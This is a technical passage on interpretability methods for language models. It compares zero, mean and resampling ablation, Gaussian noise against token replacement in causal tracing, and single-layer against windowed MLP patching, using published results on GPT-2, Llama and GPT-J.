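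Layer normalisation connects the sink to the massive activations. For example, a vector with two entries of 2,557 and −1,507 and 4,094 entries of magnitude 0.2 has a length of about 2,968. Normalisation rescales that length to 64, which reduces the two large entries to 55.1 and −32.5 and the others to a magnitude of about 0.004. Attention heads in later layers therefore receive almost the same vector at the first position on every prompt, and they can learn to detect it.

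Setting the two large entries to zero reduces the vector's length to 12.8. Normalisation then scales the other entries to 1.0, over 200 times their normalised size before the ablation, and the pattern that marked the first token is lost. Setting the two entries to their means has almost no effect. In Llama 2 7B each varies by 5.5% of its average, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that such values rise and fall together in nearly fixed proportion, a kind of change that normalisation removes.

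Models can form attention sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs and found that normalising each layer's output as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The sink measure fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%, and predictions improved slightly. The effect of an ablation at the first token therefore depends on the model's design.

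### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by overwriting the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and letting the model continue. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, on WikiText (encyclopedia articles), C4 (web pages) and PG-19 (books). A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The last column is average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

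| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

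Zeroing the same number of typical-sized values did no harm. The massive activations are therefore necessary in both models, but they carry almost no information about the text.

These experiments changed individual values in the residual stream and left the rest of the MLP layer's output unchanged, so they do not give an importance score for any MLP layer. Zero-ablating the layer that writes these values would remove them along with everything else the layer adds.

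The result does not hold for every model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment, again on the residual stream, in 17 models with massive activations. The table gives WikiText perplexity for seven of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
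| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the values to their mean was harmless in all 17 models, but the effect of zeroing them ranged from nothing to total collapse. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict how much damage zeroing would do, though it was slightly more likely to be severe when the values appear abruptly in the first few layers, stay level and vanish abruptly near the end.

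GPT-2 is among the models that are hardly affected. This reverses the pattern for the grammar-sensitive units described earlier, where zero and mean ablation agreed closely in Llama and Mistral but not in GPT-2. An ordinary unit's average can be close to zero even in a model with two huge constants at its first token, so zero and mean ablation can agree on some units and still disagree on the whole layer.

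### Removing only the MLP's contribution at the first token

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) zero-ablates the first block's MLP layer in Llama 3 8B at the first token only. The block's attention layer still updates that token, and all other positions keep their MLP output.

The vector at the first token normally grows to at least a hundred times the length of the others, but with the MLP contribution removed, it stayed within twice their length. The share of heads giving the first token an average attention of 0.3 or more fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero and stayed there through all later layers. Zero-ablating the whole layer also removes this contribution, so some of its effect would come from losing the attention sinks.

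Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured attention and the geometry of the residual stream, but did not report the effect on predictions. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed the models' massive activations. This suggests that Llama 3 8B would do badly too, but that is an inference from related models and a different intervention.

Ablating a single layer can also miss the effect. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage, and removing any one stage only weakened the effects on the residual stream, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to ablate layers 0 and 5 to 7 in Pythia and layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2 (counting from 0). In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector already has a large norm after the embedding, so no MLP layer causes this. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also mention models in which attention sinks survived the ablation.

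In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer creates the signal from the position encoding, a learned vector that the model adds to each token's embedding to mark its position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, compared several interventions on 300 texts of 40 tokens each. They measured how strongly tokens in the second half of each text attended to the first position, averaged over the heads of most later layers.

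| Intervention | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's embedding, keep its position encoding | 0.561 |
| Swap the position encodings of positions 1 and 2 after the first MLP layer has used them | 0.557 |
| Skip every MLP layer in the model | 0.283 |
| Swap the positional part of the first MLP layer's output between positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |

The last two interventions act on MLP output. Swapping one part of one layer's output had a much larger effect than skipping all the MLP layers, probably because the swap also gives position 2 the signal that belongs to position 1, so attention can shift to position 2.

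Later MLP layers in GPT-2 small process the position encoding in a similar way. The post *the curious case of the bos token* tracks the model's largest activation, in dimension 447, as it grows to about 3,000, and attributes the growth mainly to the MLP in layer 2. Because several layers contribute, later ones may be able to restore part of what a researcher removes, which could help explain why zeroing the values degrades GPT-2's performance so little. No one has tested this explanation directly.

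### MLP0 as a second embedding

At the remaining positions, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small (MLP0) rewrites the token's identity in a form that later layers can use. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. A token's embedding is therefore also the direction that raises that token's own logit, but the next token is rarely the same as the current one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, call MLP0's rewritten version the effective embedding. They compute it by passing a token's embedding through MLP0 with attention switched off, so that no other token can influence it.

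In one experiment, GPT-2 small was run on 3,000 documents, and each token's embedding was subtracted from the residual stream just after MLP0 had added its output. Removing the embeddings at that point slightly lowered the average loss over the first 1,024 positions, from 3.047 to 3.044.

This intervention acts on the residual stream and does not change MLP0's output. It shows that later layers can get all the information they need about the current token from what the first block has added, but not that MLP0's output depends on the current token alone. McDougall and colleagues found that the effective embedding did not fully account for the attention of a head in a later layer. They replaced the head's input at its most-attended tokens with only the part that lies along the effective embedding. The head's attention to those tokens averaged 0.21 beforehand, and the median change was a fall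 of 0.09.

Early MLP layers also use the preceding token in some cases. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined how twelve models assemble words that the tokeniser has split into pieces. A few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding piece to the last one, and the MLP in Layer 1 combines that signal with the last piece's embedding. The output of early MLP layers is therefore mostly, but not entirely, set by the current token, and this description is least accurate for text with many rare or long words.

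An MLP layer whose output is mostly set by the current token gets a high score whenever the replacement removes information about which token it is. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues series such as "1 2 3", "one two three" and the months. They replaced each MLP layer's output with its average over prompts whose numbers or months came in random order, then measured the fall in logit difference.

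| MLP layer | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 96.0% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 16.4% |
| 9 | 71.3% | 84.1% | 84.0% |

MLP0 and MLP9 have similar scores but different roles. Lan and colleagues decoded the residual stream into tokens after each layer. On prompts made up only of numerals, the top token was the last number in the series somewhere between MLP6 and MLP8, and the next number from MLP9 onwards, so MLP9 seems to play a large part in finding the next number. They suggest that MLP0 matters because it acts as a "further embedding". Averaging its output over many different numbers removes the information later layers need about which numbers the prompt contained, so the model can't continue the series.

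The same reasoning applies to IOI, where Wang and colleagues found that knocking out MLP0 reverses the sign of the logit difference. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned the model on IOI prompts and on corrupted versions of them, and MLP0 remained the only MLP layer with a substantial individual effect. We would expect an embedding to score highly across tasks and training data, so MLP0's persistently high score is weak evidence that the layer does anything specific to the task.

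### Why sharing the token changes the score

The output of such a layer is the sum of a constant, a part set by the current token and a remainder that depends on context. Suppose a layer adds a single number, which is 4 or 6 when the current token is "cat" and −4 or −6 when it is "dog", depending on context. All four values are equally common. The table shows the average squared change in the output for each replacement.

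| Replacement | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Zero | 26 |
| Mean over all prompts | 26 |
| Output from any other prompt | 52 |
| Mean over prompts with the same token | 1 |
| Output from another prompt with the same token | 2 |

Of the total variance of 26, 25 comes from differences between tokens and 1 comes from context. Replacements that ignore the token remove or scramble both parts, while those that share the token affect only the context part and make the layer look 1/26 as important for the same behaviour in the same model.

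Paired prompts usually share most of their tokens. The IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, and changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters only the tenth. MLP0's outputs at the first nine positions are identical on both prompts because no token can attend to a later one. At the last four positions, the tokens match, and the outputs differ only because the first attention layer attends to the tenth position. Paired resampling of MLP0 therefore changes little except at the tenth position.

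Inserting MLP0's output from the other prompt at that position gives the later layers information that the name is "Mary". If they rely on MLP0 for the token's identity, this is nearly the same as changing the name in the prompt. The effect may be large, but it mainly confirms that the answer depends on the second name, which the researcher knew when choosing the prompts.

### Checks before choosing a replacement

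A researcher can detect both kinds of output before running any ablation. For each layer and position, the first step is to compute the mean output μ over the reference prompts and the average squared distance σ² of the outputs from that mean. The constant's share of the output is then

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²)

If the score were the average squared change in the layer's output, this would be exactly the share of the zero-ablation score that comes from removing the constant. For a real importance score it is only a guide, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. The mean and spread that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B give a share of 99.7% for the largest activation and about 31% for a typical value. When the share is near 100%, zero and mean ablation may disagree sharply.

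A layer can be informative even when the constant's share is high. In the invented example (a), the layer added 10 plus a signal of 1 or −1. The constant's share was 99%, but the remaining 1% determined every answer. A researcher therefore still needs an ablation that keeps the constant and removes the variation.

The variance σ² also needs to be split into variance between tokens and variance within the same token, as in the example with "cat" and "dog". If the layer's output at a position is nearly the same across prompts with the same token there, but differs across prompts with different tokens, the layer acts as an embedding at that position. Replacing the output with a mean over varied tokens then gives a large score, while using a mean over prompts that share the token measures how much the layer adds from context.

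The effect of ablating at the first token should be measured separately, for example by running the ablation twice, once at every position and once with the first token left intact. A large gap between the two scores means that much of the effect comes from disturbing the attention sink. Li and Janson exempt the first position from zero ablation in their experiments. Exempting it is wrong, however, if the question is what the model would need to work from nothing, because the sink is then part of the answer.

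Ablation results could also depend on whether each prompt begins with a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the text for many models. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B only when that token was present.

Mean ablation should use a separate mean for each position, or at least one for the first token and another for the rest. Suppose an MLP layer writes 2,557 and −1,507 to two dimensions at the first token and nothing to them at other tokens. On prompts of 40 tokens, a single mean over all positions is about 64 and −38, and mean ablation adds those values at every token. If the other entries of the stream are 0.2 in size, as before, every token's vector now has a cosine of 0.985 with the direction that used to mark the first token, which leaves later heads little to distinguish the tokens by. On prompts of 1,000 tokens, the single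 mean is only 2.6 and −1.5. This barely affects the other tokens, but the first one loses its massive activations, much as it would under zero ablation.

Using a separate mean for each position does not solve the problem in models like Llama 2 7B, where the first full stop also has massive activations. The full stop's position varies between prompts, so the mean at position 12, for example, mixes a few prompts that have a full stop there with many that do not. Owen and colleagues located every massive activation, then used one mean for those at the first token and another for those elsewhere. A researcher ablating a whole MLP layer could do the same, or use prompts from one template so that the punctuation always falls in the same place.

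## Choosing the corrupted input

If an MLP layer gives the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts, patching that output from one run into the other changes nothing, so the layer scores zero however much the model depends on it. The choice of corrupted input therefore determines which MLP layers a patching experiment can detect.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that track the language of the prompt, but it may miss those that recall the city, because the model may do this in the same way in both languages.

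### Five ways to corrupt one IOI sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table gives the three names in order of appearance, so the clean prompt is John, Mary, John.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice | The names, but not the pattern of repetition | Where the model represents the names |
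| John, Mary, Mary | Which name repeats, and so the answer | The name and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary, John, Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | No name repeats | What is specific to IOI, such as noticing a repeated name |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names, and no name repeats | All the relevant components |

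Suppose an MLP layer only signals that the third name has occurred before. In the first three rows the third name is still a repeat, so the layer's output stays the same and its score is zero. Only the last two corruptions can give it a nonzero score. MLP0's output, by contrast, mostly depends on the current token, so it changes wherever the researcher has changed a token, and it can score high in every row of the table.

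Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of which tokens to corrupt affects results for attention heads in GPT-2 small. Three heads in the IOI circuit, called name movers, copy the answer to the output. When the researchers corrupted only the second occurrence of the subject, they detected at most one of the three, whichever corruption method and performance measure they used. When they replaced the first two names with random ones and left the third unchanged, they detected all three with both logit difference and KL divergence. They recommend trying several choices of tokens to corrupt where the task allows it.

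Heimersheim and Nanda advise making narrow changes to the prompt when exploring a model, because these help isolate what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they advise using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### Sums with the same answer

In arithmetic, the choice of prompt pair can make the same MLP layers look decisive or negligible. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, asked GPT-J (6 billion parameters) questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?". They paired each question with another that differed only in its numbers, then patched the output of one MLP layer at one position from the first run into the second. The effect was large in the first MLP layer at the positions of the numbers and in the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token.

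Stolfo and colleagues then chose pairs with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The first MLP layer still had a large effect, but the effect of the late layers nearly vanished. To compare the two settings, they summed log(1 + effect) over all MLP layers and positions, and calculated the share from the second half of the layers at the last token.

| Pairs of questions | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
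|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% |
| Same answer | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% |

The late MLP layers therefore seem to carry information about the result of the sum, and the early ones about its terms. A researcher who used only pairs with the same answer would have concluded that late MLP layers contribute little to arithmetic.

A component that does the same thing on every prompt is harder to find, because no pair of prompts will expose it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied why Llama, Gemma and Qwen models fail to count letters. They corrupted prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" by changing the word, the letter or both, and patched attention and MLP layers. They also decoded the residual stream into token probabilities at successive layers. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to almost every prompt, and the decoding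 showed that its last MLP layer widened the gap between the model's wrong answer and the correct one by about 8 percentage points.

Datta and colleagues found only traces of this suppression by patching, which they describe as the less precise of the two methods for this purpose. One possible reason is that a push towards "1" on every prompt is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching cannot detect it. The prompts also differed, since the decoding covered prompts that the model got wrong, while the patching covered only those on which it favoured the correct count.

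### Causal tracing of factual recall

The best-known evidence that MLP layers store facts comes from Gaussian noising. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. For the corrupted run, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here "The Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. They then restored chosen activations to their clean values and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered.

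The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The drop can be much larger on a single prompt, as in an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), where the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

Meng and colleagues found that restoring one MLP layer at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers together. At the last token of the subject, restoring the MLP outputs around layer 17 raised the average probability by 6.6 points to 15.0%, recovering more than a third of what the noise had removed. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by only 1.6 points.

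In a further experiment, they restored the whole residual stream at that token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then no longer helped. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made no comparable difference. They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) later used the same tracing code to choose which MLP layers of GPT-J to edit.

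Meng and colleagues also found that the result held when they matched the noise to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, when they drew it from a uniform distribution, and when they also corrupted the token after the subject. With noise only a third as strong, the model did so well on the corrupted prompts that there was little left to restore. All of these variants use noise, so they do not test whether a different kind of corruption would give the same result.

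### Noise and token replacement compared on GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda tested this with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the subject for another real one of the same length. From Meng and colleagues' data they built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". On average, GPT-2 XL gives the correct answer a probability of 49.0% and a logit 6.85 higher than the other prompt's answer. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. For comparison, they also corrupted the prompts with noise, as Meng and colleagues had.

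They then restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With token replacement, that peak did not stand out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. Noise also produced the more pronounced peak in GPT-2 large. When they patched single layers, neither method produced a strong peak in the middle of the model.

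So for the same facts in the same model, one research group could report that middle MLP layers at the subject's last token are decisive, and another that they are unremarkable. At least three things could explain the difference.

The first is the scale. Because each pair runs in both directions, the average logit difference under token replacement is exactly the negative of the clean average. The clean average is 6.85, so the gap between the two runs is 13.7. If noise entirely removed the model's preference between the two answers, the gap would be only 6.85. A patch that raised the logit difference by 1 would then have a normalised effect of 0.07 under token replacement and 0.15 under noise. The difference in scale could therefore account for a factor of two, but not a factor of five.

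Probability has a similar problem. Under token replacement, the corrupted prompt's own answer starts with an average probability of 49%. With that much probability on another answer, the same rise in the original answer's logit may increase its probability very little.

A second possible reason is that the two subjects in a pair have much in common. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both landmarks, so token replacement cannot detect an MLP layer that only marks the subject as a landmark. Noise also damages this shared information, so restoring the layer may help. But the gap between the methods also appeared in the logit difference, which would not change if a layer raised the logits of "Paris" and "Kyoto" equally. Shared information could explain that gap only if later layers need it to recall the specific city.

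Third, Zhang and Nanda propose that noise puts the model into states unlike any in training, so its usual mechanisms stop working.

### How noise affects the model

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the entries of token embeddings vary independently around zero with standard deviation σ. Adding noise with standard deviation 3σ makes an embedding √10 (about 3.2) times as long and reduces its cosine similarity with the original to 1/√10 (about 0.32), so the result is unlike the embeddings of real tokens.

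Yet the noised vector still identifies the token. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 entries, so the dot product of the noised vector with the original embedding is about 1,600σ². With an unrelated embedding it is about 0, give or take 126σ². In this idealised case, comparing the noised vector with every embedding in the vocabulary would almost always recover the right token. The model gets the fact wrong because its layers cannot extract the token's identity well enough from the noised vector.

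This may be why the method is so sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still produce the correct answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second occurrence of the subject in IOI prompts and looked for direct evidence of abnormal behaviour in GPT-2 small. They made three observations.

- On clean prompts, the name mover heads give the indirect object an average of 0.58 of their attention. Under token replacement they keep this pattern, with the two names in exchanged roles. Under noise they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21.
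- Another group of heads steers the name movers away from the subject. Restoring these heads' clean values recovered the full logit difference under token replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale), but only 0.49 under noise.
- One head in the first layer helps the model by detecting the repeated name. Under noise, its attention pattern largely disappeared, and probability and KL divergence made it look harmful.

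These results suggest that noise disrupts mechanisms as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative and say they are not claiming that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. Their three observations concern attention heads in a small model, so they do not establish that the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL is an artefact. Zhang and Nanda still recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only where no analogous tokens exist or the two prompts cannot be aligned.

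### The reverse result in arithmetic

Noise can also understate the role of MLP layers, which makes its effect hard to correct for. Zhang and Nanda found this when they repeated Stolfo and colleagues' arithmetic task on GPT-J. Each prompt contained two solved sums followed by an unsolved one, and they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They corrupted the two numbers in the last sum, either by adding noise or by replacing them with other random numbers, and then patched one MLP layer at a time at the last token.

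Token replacement gave up to four times sharper concentration than the other method for addition and subtraction, but the two nearly agreed for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda conclude that patching can be sensitive to the corruption method "in a rather unpredictable way". A sharp peak under one method is therefore not evidence that the method is more accurate, and neither method's estimate is a reliable upper or lower bound on the other's.

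These comparisons used probability and logit difference. With the measure that Stolfo and colleagues had used, the peak under token replacement became extremely pronounced. If r is the clean prompt's answer and r′ the corrupted prompt's answer, the measure is

effect = ½ · [(P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)) / P_corrupted(r) + (P_corrupted(r′) − P_patched(r′)) / P_patched(r′)]

The first term divides by the probability of r in the corrupted run. Under token replacement, the model has a different sum to solve and gives r almost no probability, so dividing by it turns a small gain into a huge score. Under noise, r usually keeps a noticeable probability.

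In an invented example, patching layer X raises the probability of r by 0.049 and patching layer Y raises it by 0.009, while the second term is 0.2 in both cases.

| P_corrupted(r) | Effect of layer X | Effect of layer Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, as under token replacement | 24.6 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 0.1, as under noise | 0.345 | 0.145 | 0.2 |

The layers do the same work in both rows, but the difference between the layers is 100 times as large in the first row. When researchers average over prompts, the few prompts with the smallest denominators can also dominate the average.

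The formula also complicates the comparison between pairs with different answers and pairs with the same answer. When r and r′ are the same token, and patching changes its probability from p to q, the measure reduces to (q − p)² / (2pq). Doubling the probability then scores only 0.25, so some of the fall in the late layers' raw effect could come from the formula. The fall from 40.2% to 4.4% is better evidence, because these percentages are shares of a total, calculated after taking logarithms. Stolfo and colleagues also repeated their analysis with differences in log probability and reached the same conclusions.

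### Replacing the subject with a trained constant

Li and Janson corrupted the subject in a third way, by replacing its token embeddings with a constant vector. They trained this vector to make the model perform as well as possible after they restored the component under test. Unlike a noised embedding, the vector contains no information about the original subject.

They used GPT-2 XL and factual prompts from Meng and colleagues and from later work. They trained the constants on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. On the test prompts, the average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% with the subject intact, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored windows of five MLP layers, either at every subject token or only at the last one. The table gives the largest share of the lost probability that any window recovered.

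| Corruption | Restored at all subject tokens | Restored at the last subject token only |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Trained constant | 35.2% | 11.1% |

Both methods show that MLP layers at the subject tokens matter, and by almost the same amount, but the effect is distributed differently across those tokens. The last subject token accounts for more than half of the effect with noise, but less than a third with a trained constant. Li and Janson take this as some evidence against the claim that the last subject token is uniquely important, and suggest that the earlier subject tokens matter more than researchers had thought.

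Compared with the trained constant, noise understated the effects of the most important attention layers and attributed small effects to many others. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no such window recovered more than 20.2% under noise. Windows around layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% under noise. The MLP results show no similar contrast, and their totals nearly match.

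The importance of the last subject token also depends on the performance measure. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLP layers at one token position at a time. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
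| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens have the larger total. Token replacement makes the last token look more important than noise does, while Li and Janson's constant makes it look less important. The experiments also differ in other ways, since Li and Janson restored all the subject tokens at once. Even so, the results leave the exact position much less certain than the general importance of MLP layers at the subject.

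Researchers still use noise despite these findings. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied Meng and colleagues' method to four models, including some that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the last subject token was an important site in the early to middle layers, and the effect came mainly from MLP layers. Multiplying activations by gradients and knocking out MLP layers both supported this location. These checks make it less likely that the site is purely a product of noise, but neither replaces the subject with another real one.

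*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traces facts in models whose MLP layers consist of many separate "experts", only a few of which process each token. It scores each patch by the logit difference between the true answer and a chosen false one, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33. This avoids crediting a layer that raises both logits equally. Zhang and Nanda found that noise and token replacement gave different results under logit difference too, so using this metric does not settle which corruption to choose.

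### The reference set for a mean

Mean ablation needs no corrupted prompt, but the set of prompts it averages over plays the same role. As Miller and colleagues note, the ablation removes only what varies across that set. Researchers have used at least three kinds of set: general text, prompts from the task, and corrupted versions of those prompts.

Suppose an MLP layer adds one number to the residual stream. On general text, this number averages 0 with a variance of 100. On any prompt with an IOI template, the layer adds 5, plus 3 if a name repeats, plus 1 or −1 depending on the names. IOI prompts repeat a name, so the layer's output on them is 7 or 9. The table shows the average squared change when a researcher replaces that output with each mean. The last column uses a mean over only ten prompts, drawn separately from the test prompts.

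| Reference set | Exact mean | Information removed | Squared change, exact mean | Squared change, ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0 | Template, repetition and names | 65 | 75 |
| ABC prompts, where no name repeats | 5 | Repetition and names | 10 | 10.1 |
| IOI prompts | 8 | Names | 1 | 1.1 |

The same layer's estimated importance is 65 times as large with the first mean as with the third. All three estimates are correct, but they measure different things. Using the mean over general text measures everything the layer does on these prompts that it does not do on average text, including recognising the kind of sentence. Using the mean over ABC prompts measures only what the layer contributes to detecting the repeated name, plus anything specific to the names themselves. Using the mean over IOI prompts leaves the signal for repetition in place.

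Whether the mean is taken over the task or its corrupted version may matter little for most components. In Li and Janson's tests on GPT-2 small, the two means gave almost the same average score. Because that score is averaged over 156 components, the two means could still differ greatly for a few of them, and a component that detects repetition is the most likely candidate.

The size of the set matters too, because averaging over n prompts adds the set's variance divided by n to the expected squared change. The IOI and ABC prompts in the example have a variance of 1, so averaging over ten of them adds 0.1. General text has a variance of 100, so ten prompts add 10, and it takes 1,000 to reach 0.1. A mean over general text therefore needs a much larger set than a mean over prompts from a template. To check whether a set is large enough, a researcher can compute the mean on two separate halves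 of it and see whether the layer's score stays the same.

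## Choosing how much to replace at once

Importance scores measured at one granularity are often a poor guide to scores at another. A layer can seem unimportant when ablated alone but belong to a group that is essential to the model's performance.

### All the MLP layers together and one at a time

In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues knocked out each MLP layer of GPT-2 small on its own, then all of them except the first in a single run. They used mean ablation over ABC prompts, with a separate mean for each template, because the same position may hold a name in one template and a verb in another. An average across templates would remove information about grammar as well as names.

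With nothing replaced, the logit difference averaged 3.56. Ablating MLP0 reversed its sign, probably because later layers get each token's identity from that layer. None of the other eleven MLP layers seemed to matter much on its own, but ablating all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, about the same as ablating MLP0. This corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong name. One possible reason is that the subject's name occurs twice in the prompt, so attention heads that copy names will favour it unless something prevents them.

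These results do not show whether the eleven layers are redundant. Knocking out all eleven together lowered the logit difference by 4.66, or 0.42 per layer. If each layer independently contributed 0.42, knocking out any one of them would lower the logit difference by only 12%, so each might look unimportant even though the eleven losses add up to 4.66. Alternatively, several layers might supply the same information, so that the logit difference falls little until most of them are knocked out.

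An invented example shows how the scores from replacing layers one at a time can relate to the score from replacing them together. MLP layers A and B add signals a and b to the residual stream. Each signal is normally 1 and becomes 0 when its layer's output is replaced. The table shows how much the logit difference falls for three ways later layers might use the signals.

| Logit difference | A replaced | B replaced | Sum of the two | Both replaced |
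|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5a + 1.5b | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 × the larger of a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 × a × b | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

When later layers need only the larger of the two signals, ablating either MLP layer alone gives a score of zero because the other one is still there. The pair is nevertheless responsible for the whole logit difference, so it is a mistake to conclude that the layers are negligible together because each is negligible alone. When later layers multiply the signals, adding up the single-layer scores overstates the pair's importance because it counts the same loss twice.

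Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. The joint effect of replacing several components is the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, every triple and every larger group. For two layers, the interaction is

interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

which is 0, 3 and −3 in the three rows of the table. Eleven layers have 2,036 such terms, so nobody is likely to measure them all. A cheaper check is to knock out the layers cumulatively, first one, then two, then three, and compare each further fall with that layer's single score. If the two agree all the way, the layers act more or less independently. If the single scores are small and the fall comes mostly at the end, the layers are probably redundant.

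Replacing more components can even do less damage. In one IOI experiment, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads with outputs from ABC prompts and left the MLP layers running. Replacing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Once the circuit's heads are replaced, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name, so replacing them too recovers some of the logit difference. We should expect that MLP layers can do this too, in which case a small effect from replacing several layers together would not rule out large effects from some of those layers.

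A joint knockout also gives the remaining components more unusual inputs. In the IOI study, the later attention heads received a residual stream containing averages in place of the outputs of up to ten MLP layers. Some of the fall to −1.1 may therefore be spoofing, and a single joint score cannot separate that from the loss of information.

### Windows of adjacent layers

Researchers often replace a window of neighbouring layers rather than one layer or all of them, as Meng and colleagues did in their causal tracing of GPT-2 XL. In sliding-window patching, researchers move the window through the model one layer at a time and record the joint effect at each step.

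Zhang and Nanda checked how much of that effect comes from patching the layers together. They kept the original settings, with noise on the subject and probability as the measure, and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token. For each window, they compared the effect of restoring all its layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. In the middle of the model, the highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for windows of five and 1.59 times for windows of ten. With other measures and another kind of corruption, the highest joint effect was typically at least 20% above the highest sum.

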